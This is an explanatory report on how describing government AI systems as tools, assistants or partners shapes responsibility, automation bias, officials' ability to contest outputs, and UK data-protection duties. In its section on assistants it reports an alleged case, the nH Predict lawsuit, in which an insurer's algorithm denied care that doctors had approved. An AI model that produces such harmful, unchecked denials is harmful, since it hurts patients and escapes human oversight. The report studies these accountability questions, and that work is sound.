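# Tool, assistant or partner: how descriptions of AI affect responsibility for government decisions

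## Descriptions of AI and kinds of responsibility

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which firm to inspect and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Some agencies call these systems tools, some call them assistants or recommenders, and a few call them partners, colleagues or staff. An agency can change the description without changing the software. The description matters for government if it affects whom people hold responsible for a decision, how carefully officials check the system's output, or whether officials can dispute that output.

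A single official can use several of these words at once. Futian, a district of Shenzhen in China, launched AI "employees". Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's digital services bureau, then explained that the AI tools would only assist in decision-making and that the "employees" were "merely assisting civil servants", China Daily reported.

An invented case helps show how the choice of description might matter. A benefits officer opens a claim and sees "recommend: suspend payment" at the top of her screen. She signs, and the payment stops. The system has found that the claimant declared lower earnings than the employer reported. The employer's figure was wrong, and the employer has sent a letter correcting it. The letter is in the file, but the officer has not opened it.

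At least four parties contributed to this. The vendor built the system and could have tested it on claims with corrected earnings, or shown the reason beside the recommendation. A manager set the threshold at which a mismatch triggers a recommendation, and could have set it higher. The officer could have read the letter or telephoned the claimant. The agency bought the system, trained the officer and set her daily number of claims, and could have done each differently. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a similar case: an employee who rates job applicants with software, has had too little training to know its limits, and works under time pressure for managers who want her to use it. With other training, incentives or deadlines, she would have spent more time judging the candidates herself.

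### Tool, assistant and partner

The three descriptions differ in what they imply about who produced the output and who has to check it.

If the system is a tool, its recommendation counts as the officer's own work, just as a sum on a calculator counts as the work of whoever pressed the keys, so she has to check it. If the system is an assistant, it prepares something and a named person decides. Its recommendation is most like a junior clerk's memo, which the officer did not write but ought to read critically before she adopts it. If the system is a partner, it shares the work of deciding. People in teams check some of their colleagues' work and rely on the rest, so calling the system a partner leaves unclear whether the officer should check its recommendation or rely on it.

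People need not draw these implications from ordinary words, but some seem to. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers who work with language models, one researcher said that once a system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants described delaying or avoiding capable systems when they could not establish who would answer for errors. They also found the teammate idea useful for brainstorming, where the output stays provisional. That exception is fairly large for designers but small for a benefits agency, where a decision can stop payments that someone lives on. The participants were reporting their own unease, and the study did not compare their responses to the same system under two names.

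### Label, output form and real authority

The label is easy to confuse with the form of the system's output and with the authority the system really has.

Take the form first. Researchers often sort government systems by their role in a decision, for instance by whether they suggest, take over or replace a human judgement. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, object that a "suggesting" system could produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. For the officer the difference is considerable. A score of 0.83 leaves her to work out what to do. A recommendation names the act. A draft letter to the claimant supplies the act and the reasons, and lacks only a signature. A vendor could sell all of these as an "assistant". The form may well matter more than the name: Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What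 is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite an earlier review in which over-reliance tended to rise when a system proposed specific actions instead of merely supporting analysis. (Court records from before and after such a change, discussed later, test this on judges.)

Authority is harder to see, because it lies in office rules and habits. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the systems they used every day. They class a system that makes recommendations as an assistant if evaluating and overriding its output is a normal part of the job, and as a manager if the organisation expects people to follow the output and justify any departure from it. A recruiting director in the second situation said that once the recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".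 Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. Each role also coincided with one line of work, so the contrast between assistant and manager is partly a contrast between hospital doctors and people on shift schedules. However, the test for telling an assistant from a manager does not depend on the sample, and it can be applied to public offices without much trouble.

The system is a manager in Lee and colleagues' sense if the officer must write a memo to her own manager every time she declines to suspend a payment, even if her agency calls the system a tool.

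The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found this gap when it reported on automated recruitment in 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, many employers had described their tools as decision-support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. A name or description can also overstate a system's authority. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) credits the district's "AI Digital Employee 2.0" with autonomous decision-making. But in the use it describes, the system sorts through citizens' complaints and suggests improvements, and each department must still assign a member of staff to oversee it.

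*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, found that the AI's role was easier to interpret when considered together with who had control and who was responsible. The clinical studies in the audit formed separate bodies of evidence on medical advice, simulated team coordination and oversight. A result about "AI teammates" may therefore be about advice, and readers have to check the study's set-up to find out.

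### Kinds of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for the suspended payment?" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. It applies to anyone or anything that contributed a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The officer who signed, the manager who set the threshold, the vendor who supplied the model and the employer who made the original mistake are all causally responsible. So is the system, since causing something doesn't require a mind.

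Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which describes this sense in terms of whose duty it was to do something about a problem. Checking the recommendation was the officer's duty. Porter and colleagues add criteria for whether an organisation has assigned a role properly. The holder must have the skills and support to perform it, and it must not conflict with their other duties. An agency that tells the officer to check every file thoroughly and to clear eighty by five o'clock has met neither criterion.

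Moral responsibility requires more than causing the suspension. The officer must also have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. If both conditions hold, it is fair to ask her for her reasons. She is to blame only if she also fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. She probably did if she had ten minutes to spare and could open the letter with one click, but probably not if the screen hid it. In that case, attention should move to whoever designed the screen.

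Legal responsibility concerns who can be sanctioned or made to pay compensation. Porter and colleagues cover criminal and civil liability but not public law, which governs public bodies and so needs to be added here. A claimant who wants the payment back would usually challenge the agency's decision, and could win without showing that the officer was careless.

On this framework an AI system can have causes and tasks to its name but no moral or legal duties. It has no legal duties because no legal system recognises it as a person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Talk of transferring moral duties to it is therefore illegitimate, and can serve as cover for the people upstream. The opposite injustice is just as familiar. The nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. (Some philosophers think that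 advanced systems leave a "responsibility gap", where nobody meets the conditions. The next section takes up that argument.)

Accountability is a relation between people in which one has a duty to explain and justify a decision to another who can impose consequences. Loi and Spielkamp break it into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanction. Answerability can fail even when people are honest. In Loi and Spielkamp's example, an employee who uses software to rate job applicants gives her true reasons, but they are poor ones because she does not know that the software is unsuitable for the post. The unsuccessful candidate may be entitled to an explanation from her but not from the boss who made her use it. The benefits officer could easily end up in the same position. Lee and colleagues interviewed a banker who had done so, and who had to explain loan refusals issued by an automated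 system.

Felt responsibility is the extent to which the officer sees the outcome as her own doing. When a claimant's payment is stopped, she may feel guilty, or she may think that the system stopped it. Neither reaction changes her legal position, but either could change how she reviews the next file.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tried to put numbers on the distance between what people contribute and what they think they contribute. For simple yes-or-no decisions their measure of the human share is

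Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's decision, Y is the system's output, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the decision that remains for someone who already knows the output. If the officer always copies the system, nothing remains and her share is 0. If her decisions are independent of the output, her share is 1.

Suppose the system recommends suspension in 50 of 100 claims, and the officer departs from it 4 times, twice in each direction. Then H(X) is 1 bit, H(X|Y) is about 0.24 bits, and her share is about 0.24, even though she signed all 100 decisions. An officer can therefore sign every file and still make only a small causal contribution. The measure ignores the quality of decisions, so an officer who tossed a coin for each claim would score the maximum of 1.

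In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that the theoretical values of this measure correlated strongly with both participants' behaviour and their ratings of their own contribution. People can apparently tell when they are adding little. But these were classification tasks that affected no real claimant, and rating one's contribution is not quite the same as taking responsibility for the result.

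### Automation bias and how to measure it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the officer acts on a wrong output, as when she suspends the payment despite the letter. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system didn't alert her, as when she approves an unflagged claim even though the payslips plainly contradict the form.

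Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as an instance of the bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that a person with the right expertise could have recognised it with proper effort. This excludes mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload. If the officer had forty seconds per claim, she still made an error, but staffing explains it. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, where the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, where she looks and follows the machine anyway. An officer who leaves the letter unopened shows the weak form, which is closer to negligence, while one who reads it and still signs shows the strong form, which is deference.

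Counting how often officials agree with the machine does not show whether they have automation bias. For example, suppose the officer handles 100 claims and the system is wrong on 10 of them.

| | System right (90 claims) | System wrong (10 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the output | 88 | 8 |
| Officer departs from it | 2 | 2 |
| Her errors with the system | 2 | 8 |
| Her errors without it | not given | 3 |

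She agrees with the system 96% of the time. Even a flawless officer would agree 90% of the time because the system is usually right, so a high agreement rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping. The sign of bias is in the right-hand column, where the system's wrong outputs led her to make 8 errors instead of the 3 she would have made unaided.

In the table, she makes 10 errors in all with the system, as many as the system would have made alone, because her two good catches and her two mistaken overrides cancel out. Her review therefore adds nothing to accuracy. The system may still have improved her work, even though it also biased her. If she would have made 12 errors unaided on the 90 claims the system got right, it prevented 10 errors on those claims and led her to make 5 more on the 10 it got wrong.

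Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that correct alerts reduced prescribing errors and wrong alerts increased them. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases with no alerts, correct alerts or wrong alerts. Without alerts, students missed a dangerous prescription in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and wrong alerts, which did not mention the danger, raised it to 77.8%. Students withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and in 64.3% of cases with a false alert against it. They had a drug reference on screen and were told to double-check against it. Because the participants were students and the system failed far more often than any hospital would tolerate, the percentages should not be applied to practising doctors, let alone to benefits officers. Studies of those groups could still use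 the design, which measures each kind of error against an unaided baseline.

Another way to get a baseline is to record the person's judgement before the advice appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calls the resulting measure the rate of "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues report an experiment of this type with 28 pathology experts. In 560 estimates with AI help, the experts replaced their own view with the system's 67 times. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times, a negative consultation rate of about 7%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases in which the first judgement already matches the advice show nothing about reliance. This is why the officer's 3 unaided errors have to be subtracted from her 8.

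Published rates often cover only one of two kinds of error. People can follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the system fails to flag (an error of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy in 3.9%. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so the cadets may be just as likely as anyone else to make errors of omission.

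Agencies seldom have a baseline. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the European Union's AI law, which explicitly names automation bias, and concludes that a single decision will rarely prove that the bias occurred. For many decisions, nobody knows the correct outcome either. The officer's agency could discover the employer's letter, but it would have much more trouble establishing whether a claimant "made reasonable efforts to find work".

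### What an official needs in order to disagree

An official contests an output by questioning it, overriding it or getting it corrected. This differs from a claimant's appeal, which usually comes after payments have stopped. To contest an output, an official needs information, time, authority and some assurance that disagreeing will not count against her.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a stricter philosophical version. An overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power over the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. All four conditions must hold, so an officer who has full authority to reverse a suspension but doesn't know why the system proposed it is not an effective overseer. Regulators set similar requirements in more practical terms. According to the law firm Burges Salmon,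 the British regulator's draft guidance requires a reviewer to look at the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The European law, as Laux and Ruschemeier quote it, requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Time gets less attention in these lists than it deserves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes it, along with mental effort and the harm delay would cause, in judging whether an intervention is feasible. The officer might be able to accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a page of reasons to reject it. In practice, she could then use her authority to disagree only when she had time to write them. The section on systems in use covers how agencies arrange this.

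The last condition concerns what happens to the benefits officer afterwards. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work on NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. Doctors who prescribe outside its recommendations risk being marked as overprescribers, which could harm their reputation and even their licence. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment tools they did not think especially reliable, because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Both groups may see the tools' faults clearly, so automation bias need not explain their behaviour. The benefits officer has a similar incentive. If she follows a wrong recommendation, her colleagues will probably call it a system error, but if she overrides a right one, the mistake will be attributed to her. She might therefore sign even after reading the letter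 and believing all of it.

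## Arguments for calling AI a tool, an assistant or a partner

The benefits officer's fear of blame comes mainly from her agency's incentives, but several scholars think that what the agency calls the system also matters. Their arguments are about what agencies should say, and most assume that people respond to the wording. Later sections cover the experiments that test this assumption.

### Tool

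The case for "tool" rests on the claim that a machine cannot answer for anything:

1. Someone must answer for every decision a public body makes.
2. Only people can answer for decisions.
3. What an agency calls a system affects whom people expect to answer.
4. "Tool" directs their attention to people, while "collaborator" directs some of it to the system.
5. Agencies should therefore call AI systems tools.

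Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, uses a definition of agency to support the claim that only people can answer for decisions. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. The argument is weak because it depends on machines' current abilities. Systems that plan a task in several steps and then revise the plan already do something that looks like forethought, so the argument may need defending again with each new model.

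Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give a reason that should last longer. Bureaucracies control their staff partly through penalties, such as a lost promotion, which work because people mind them and cannot choose to stop minding. A developer could build an AI system that responds to penalties, but its operator or an attacker could remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. This argument does not depend on how clever the system is or whether it is conscious.

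Both works also object to the word "collaboration". Margaryan quotes critics who think collaboration requires "agents of similar status", capable of comparable moral agency or responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson think the word confuses officials about their own agency and even compromises it. Neither work tests whether the word has this effect.

However, this does not show which people must answer. Calling AI a "tool" usually implies that the user is responsible. According to Loi and Spielkamp, someone who delegates a task keeps full responsibility if she sets the goals, has a reasonable guarantee that the system merely carries out her will, and understands how relying on it affects her own beliefs. A person adding up figures on a calculator comes close to meeting these conditions, but the benefits officer does not. She didn't choose the threshold for a mismatch, may not know what it is, and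 read "recommend: suspend payment" before looking at anything else.

Schmitz and Bryson accept this objection, even though they think only people can be responsible. In the sense they take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, a tool has a set purpose and gets its meaning from a person who applies it to a problem. A general-purpose model that comes from one of a few global companies and can call on other digital services by itself fits this description poorly. They also note that digital systems tend to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few designers and data analysts. An analyst who sets the mismatch threshold in effect helps decide thousands of claims, but a claimant who hears that the agency "uses a tool" will probably think of the officer.

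### The responsibility gap

A defender of "tool" could reply that people already know how to divide responsibility for tools between users and makers. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. The person who lit it is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode. The operating instructions, written or understood, transfer control, and therefore responsibility, from the maker to the user.

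Matthias argues that this practice fails for learning machines. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a given case. Nobody then has enough control to be responsible, so blaming anyone would be unjust. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the lift had adjusted itself to the traffic in the building.

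Matthias rejects expert checks of every output as a remedy for machines such as a lung cancer detector meant for places with no experienced pathologist. A clinic with an available expert would not need the machine. Supervision can also be impossible for economic reasons.

How far this applies to a benefits office depends on the software. Matthias sees little difficulty with systems built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. A rule that compares two earnings figures is one example. A neural network is harder because people can only test its behaviour, and a network that keeps learning from officers' decisions is the hardest case. The benefits office also has an officer who checks the output. If she has only forty seconds per claim, her checking may be worthless, but the manager who set that limit can be held responsible for it.

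*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that a loss of control does not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Its main example is a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she chose to drive knowing the risk. Likewise, someone who deploys an autonomous system knowing what kinds of accident it can cause is responsible for those accidents, even if nobody could have predicted the particular one. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where the harm was unforeseeable.

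Wrongly stopped payments are about the most foreseeable harm a benefits system could do, so the agency that bought the system is in the same position as the driver. The officer is not, because she did not choose to use it. She is closer to the soldier in another of the chapter's examples, who orders a drone to fire after it has wrongly identified its target. The chapter suggests that most people would hold the soldier responsible for the death, but less so than if the soldier had used a pistol.

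Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI produces too much responsibility. Kiener starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, and Kiener concludes that he owes them an answer. More generally, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she did nothing wrong, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. By this test, the officer, her manager, the vendor's engineers and the people who bought the system are all answerable for the suspended payment.

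Kiener admits that this leads to a dilemma, because nobody could question all of these people about every wrong suspension, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Answers alone are also probably not enough, because accountability requires someone who can impose consequences. Kiener, though, thinks that once people had a fair practice of answering to each other, it would be unclear why they still needed blame, except where an inquiry found fault. A claimant whose rent went unpaid might well settle for the money and a truthful explanation.

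Some philosophers think a responsibility gap would be tolerable if one existed. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome one. The handbook chapter points out that a programmer can sometimes prevent a repeat of an error by fixing the software, even when there is no one to punish. This helps future claimants only if someone has the job of fixing the software.

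### The problem of many hands

Even where several people are plainly responsible, it may be very hard to say who is responsible for what. The handbook chapter gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the ship was already unstable. Investigators had to divide responsibility among many people, but there was no gap in responsibility.

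Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decisions, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejects the two usual solutions, which assign responsibility by rank or to the organisation as a whole, because both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to judge officials personally, by asking roughly whether an official contributed to the outcome (the causal criterion) and whether she did so willingly (the volitional criterion). Officials can offer excuses under either criterion. The benefits officer could say that the threshold caused the suspension, or that her quota gave her no real choice.

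Officials had such excuses long before machine learning. AI mostly adds more people to the decision, such as the vendor's engineers and the suppliers of its data. A later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), adds that the problem of many hands also makes failures harder to investigate and correct. An agency that cannot tell whether the threshold, the screen or the quota led to its wrong suspensions does not know which of them to change.

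### Assistant

"Assistant" looks like a sensible response to many hands, because the agency picks out one pair of them in advance:

1. An official who makes the final decision can explain it and bear the consequences.
2. The system influences her decision, and an honest description should admit this.
3. People already know how to treat an assistant's work: they read it critically and answer for whatever they adopt.
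4. Agencies should therefore call the system an assistant and name the official who decides.

This depends on whether the official really decides. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that is partly about the same question. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. The patients had cover under Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public insurance scheme for older people. The families allege that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew its error rate was 90% but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

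The company is in effect defending itself by describing the algorithm as an assistant. That description may be accurate, but calling the algorithm a "guide" does not show that it is. Better evidence would be how often reviewers departed from the algorithm and what happened to them when they did.

Such reviewers may unfairly take the blame for the whole system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Elish's main cases are accidents in which the operators did make mistakes, so the question is how much blame they deserved.

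At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error, though the plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to repair it.

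Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots mishandled a stall that they had time to correct. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

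A benefits agency could create the same arrangement with one sentence in its procurement documents saying that the system "assists" and the officer decides. A wrong recommendation would then still meet the specification, and any wrong decision would be the officer's.

Elish doesn't think that every operator ends up in this position. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Its technicians had no way of knowing about the fault except from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public only about two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Wrong suspensions fall somewhere between these cases. They usually come to light slowly,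 as the overdoses did, but the officer had a warning in the file. Elish's evidence comes from accident reports and press coverage, so it shows that blame can land on the operator without showing how often it does. (A later section covers experiments on whom the public blames.)

Despite this danger, "assistant" may still suit some offices. Schmitz and Bryson describe people in a moral crumple zone as averse to punishment but lacking discretion. An officer who has time to read the file has discretion, so it is fair to call her the decider, but if she has only forty seconds per claim she has little discretion, regardless of her job description.

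### Partner

Supporters of "partner" can say that both other names understate what the system does:

1. A description should be true to the way people and systems make the decision.
2. In some offices each contributes something the other lacks. The system compares thousands of records, while the officer can telephone the employer.
3. Joint work goes better when each side can challenge the other.
4. "Partner" invites challenge in both directions, while "tool" and "assistant" suggest that only the official does the questioning.
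5. Where decisions are made jointly, agencies should therefore call the system a partner.

The point about mutual challenge is sound, because a system that prompted the officer to compare the payslips with the form could prevent an error of omission. But a designer could add that prompt to a system with any name. Calling the system a "partner" might even make mutual challenge less likely. Schmitz and Bryson cite research suggesting that systems with human-like features, such as natural language, have more influence on how officials use their discretion, somewhat as a group influences its members. If "partner" strengthens that effect, most of the challenges will come from the system rather than the officer.

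Early visions of partnership gave computers a smaller role than newer ones do. Margaryan quotes the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a "symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work. An agency could accurately call such a computer an "assistant". The newer idea of "conjoined agency", which Margaryan criticises, treats both people and computers as agents.

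This argument goes wrong because a system can help cause a decision without being able to answer for it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that an artificial agent could be accountable without being responsible, and that people could censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these are simply takedowns, which cybersecurity staff carry out every day. They see little value in saying that someone who swats a fly is attributing responsibility to it. Deleting a faulty benefits system would stop its errors, but it would not impose a penalty on any partner.

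The system also cannot answer for the suspension. It could generate a fluent explanation, which might be correct. But if the explanation turned out to be false, the system would face no consequences, and the claimant would still need to find a person who had taken responsibility for it.

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for the result, a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistakenly treated something as a moral agent. This may be worse than a gap people can see, because a claimant who hears that "the digital colleague made an error" may accept that explanation and not realise she could complain that nobody is responsible. Vendors also have a reason to encourage the mistake. Schmitz and Bryson point out that if a machine's moral standing depended on how people perceived it, a company could gain that standing for its product through advertising.

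Killoran and Park agree that treating AI as responsible absolves designers and institutions, but they think blaming a machine can still be informative. "I don't know how it works" suggests a lack of transparency, "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people have lost authority, and "it should never allow that to happen" suggests a breach of shared norms. An agency could learn a good deal by collecting such complaints from its officers, but it would have to treat them as evidence about its own choices. That is harder if it has already accepted that its AI "partner" was at fault.

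### AI as part of the bureaucracy

Schmitz and Bryson conclude that, at least in a bureaucracy, AI need not be classed as either a tool or a moral subject. Government offices already contain many things that are neither, such as written procedures, filing systems and chains of command. These have no moral status, but they shape what officials can do and who answers for it. Schmitz and Bryson would treat AI the same way, as part of an organisation's "muscles, sinews, and ligaments". AI would increase what the organisation can do, while officials, who ultimately answer to voters, would decide what the organisation should do.

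The comparison draws on the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An officer can already justify a suspension by citing a regulation she did not write, because other people answer for the regulation. Schmitz and Bryson think she could cite an AI system's output in a similar way, as long as the agency has arranged for someone to answer for the system.

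They set three requirements:

- **Human accountability.** An agency must maintain clear and just lines of accountability that attribute every outcome to people who have both discretion and something to lose. Vendors and consultancies must fall within the responsibility of some such person.
- **Verification.** People must be able to check that the system works correctly where they use it. They need not understand its inner workings. If a system marks the points on which two documents conflict, for example, someone can read the documents and see whether it is right.
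- **Legitimacy and stewardship.** An agency should introduce AI only where it does not inhibit the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability of government. Stability depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, so that some of them will question an instruction that others accept. A single system that shapes every officer's decisions could reduce that variety.

This proposal avoids the main objection to "partner", because the system never bears responsibility. It also accounts for hidden influence better than "tool" does. People understand that a regulation shapes the decisions of the officer who applies it, and an agency that regarded its mismatch threshold as a kind of regulation would expect someone senior to defend it.

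The problem of many hands remains. The framework requires clear and just lines of accountability but has no rule for dividing responsibility for a wrong suspension among the officer, her manager and the people who bought the system. An agency could assign the shares before anything goes wrong, which would make Kiener's problem of arbitrary selection less severe. It would have to avoid assigning all responsibility to the most senior person. Holding a minister responsible for a threshold she has never heard of would be assigning responsibility by rank, which Thompson rejects.

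The framework protects officers from becoming crumple zones only if they can verify the output. Schmitz and Bryson claim that this is always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read both the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. That seems too optimistic, because some judgements, such as whether a claimant made reasonable efforts to find work, have no definite answer to check against. Testing the whole system doesn't help an officer verify individual decisions either. A system that is right on 90 claims out of 100 might pass its evaluation, but the officer would still have to find the ten it got wrong. Matthias anticipated this point in discussing lifts, arguing that a statistical guarantee of good performance does not establish who is responsible for a particular failure.

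The comparison with rules has limits too. A legislature or senior official has to adopt a new regulation, and the officer can read it, but a vendor may be able to change a model with an update that nobody in the agency examines. Under the framework, the agency would have to control such updates, probably through its contract with the vendor, before an officer could cite the system's output as she cites a rule.

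The framework also does not specify what the officer should see on her screen. Neither "infrastructure" nor "partner" makes clear whether she has to check a recommendation. An agency could leave out the noun and write: "The earnings check found a mismatch. The head of the benefits unit is responsible for this check. You are responsible for reading the file, and you may decide otherwise." The officer would then know her role, but she would still need enough time to open the letter.

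## Legal duties that depend on how an AI system is described

An agency's legal duties often depend on whether an AI system makes a decision or only helps an official make it. Legislators have mostly ignored labels such as "tool" and "partner", and an agency gains nothing in law by choosing one over the other. The agency or its vendor is usually the first to say whether the system decides or assists. If they say it only assists, several safeguards can stop applying before anyone outside has looked at how the officials work.

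### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, has special rules for significant decisions that are solely automated. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote these rules, and the new version has applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, as stopping a benefit does.

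When a decision is both significant and solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If an official was meaningfully involved, the article requires none of this.

The classification used to matter more, because the old Article 22 generally prohibited such decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". While the reform was still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that it would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where "special category" data were involved.

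That exception covers much of the work on benefits, because special category data include health information. Article 22B prohibits solely automated decisions that use such data unless the person has explicitly consented, or a contract or the law provides a basis for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. Describing a system as merely assisting can therefore determine whether the process for deciding a disability benefit is lawful. If an application involves no sensitive data, the description determines whether the applicant gets the safeguards.

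The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has published draft guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects a reviewer to apply its criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, since reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

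An agency cannot rely on its complaints desk for human involvement either. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO separates human involvement, which is part of making the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. The criteria could still change. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), it still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

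The ICO's work on recruitment found that many employers wrongly described their tools as decision support. It also shows that the test can classify decisions within a single process differently. In a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers beside a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though she made each one herself.

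If the benefits officer instead reads the flagged claims carefully and approves the rest without opening them, the approvals are the automated decisions, because granting a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing one does.

The ICO says employers must either review every candidate properly or accept that the system makes the decisions and provide the required safeguards. When an organisation does neither, describing the system as only supporting decisions leads to fewer duties, and this can happen without any dishonesty. Many vendors had not designed or marketed their recruitment tools to make decisions, but employers used them that way, so descriptions that were accurate when the tools were sold became false.

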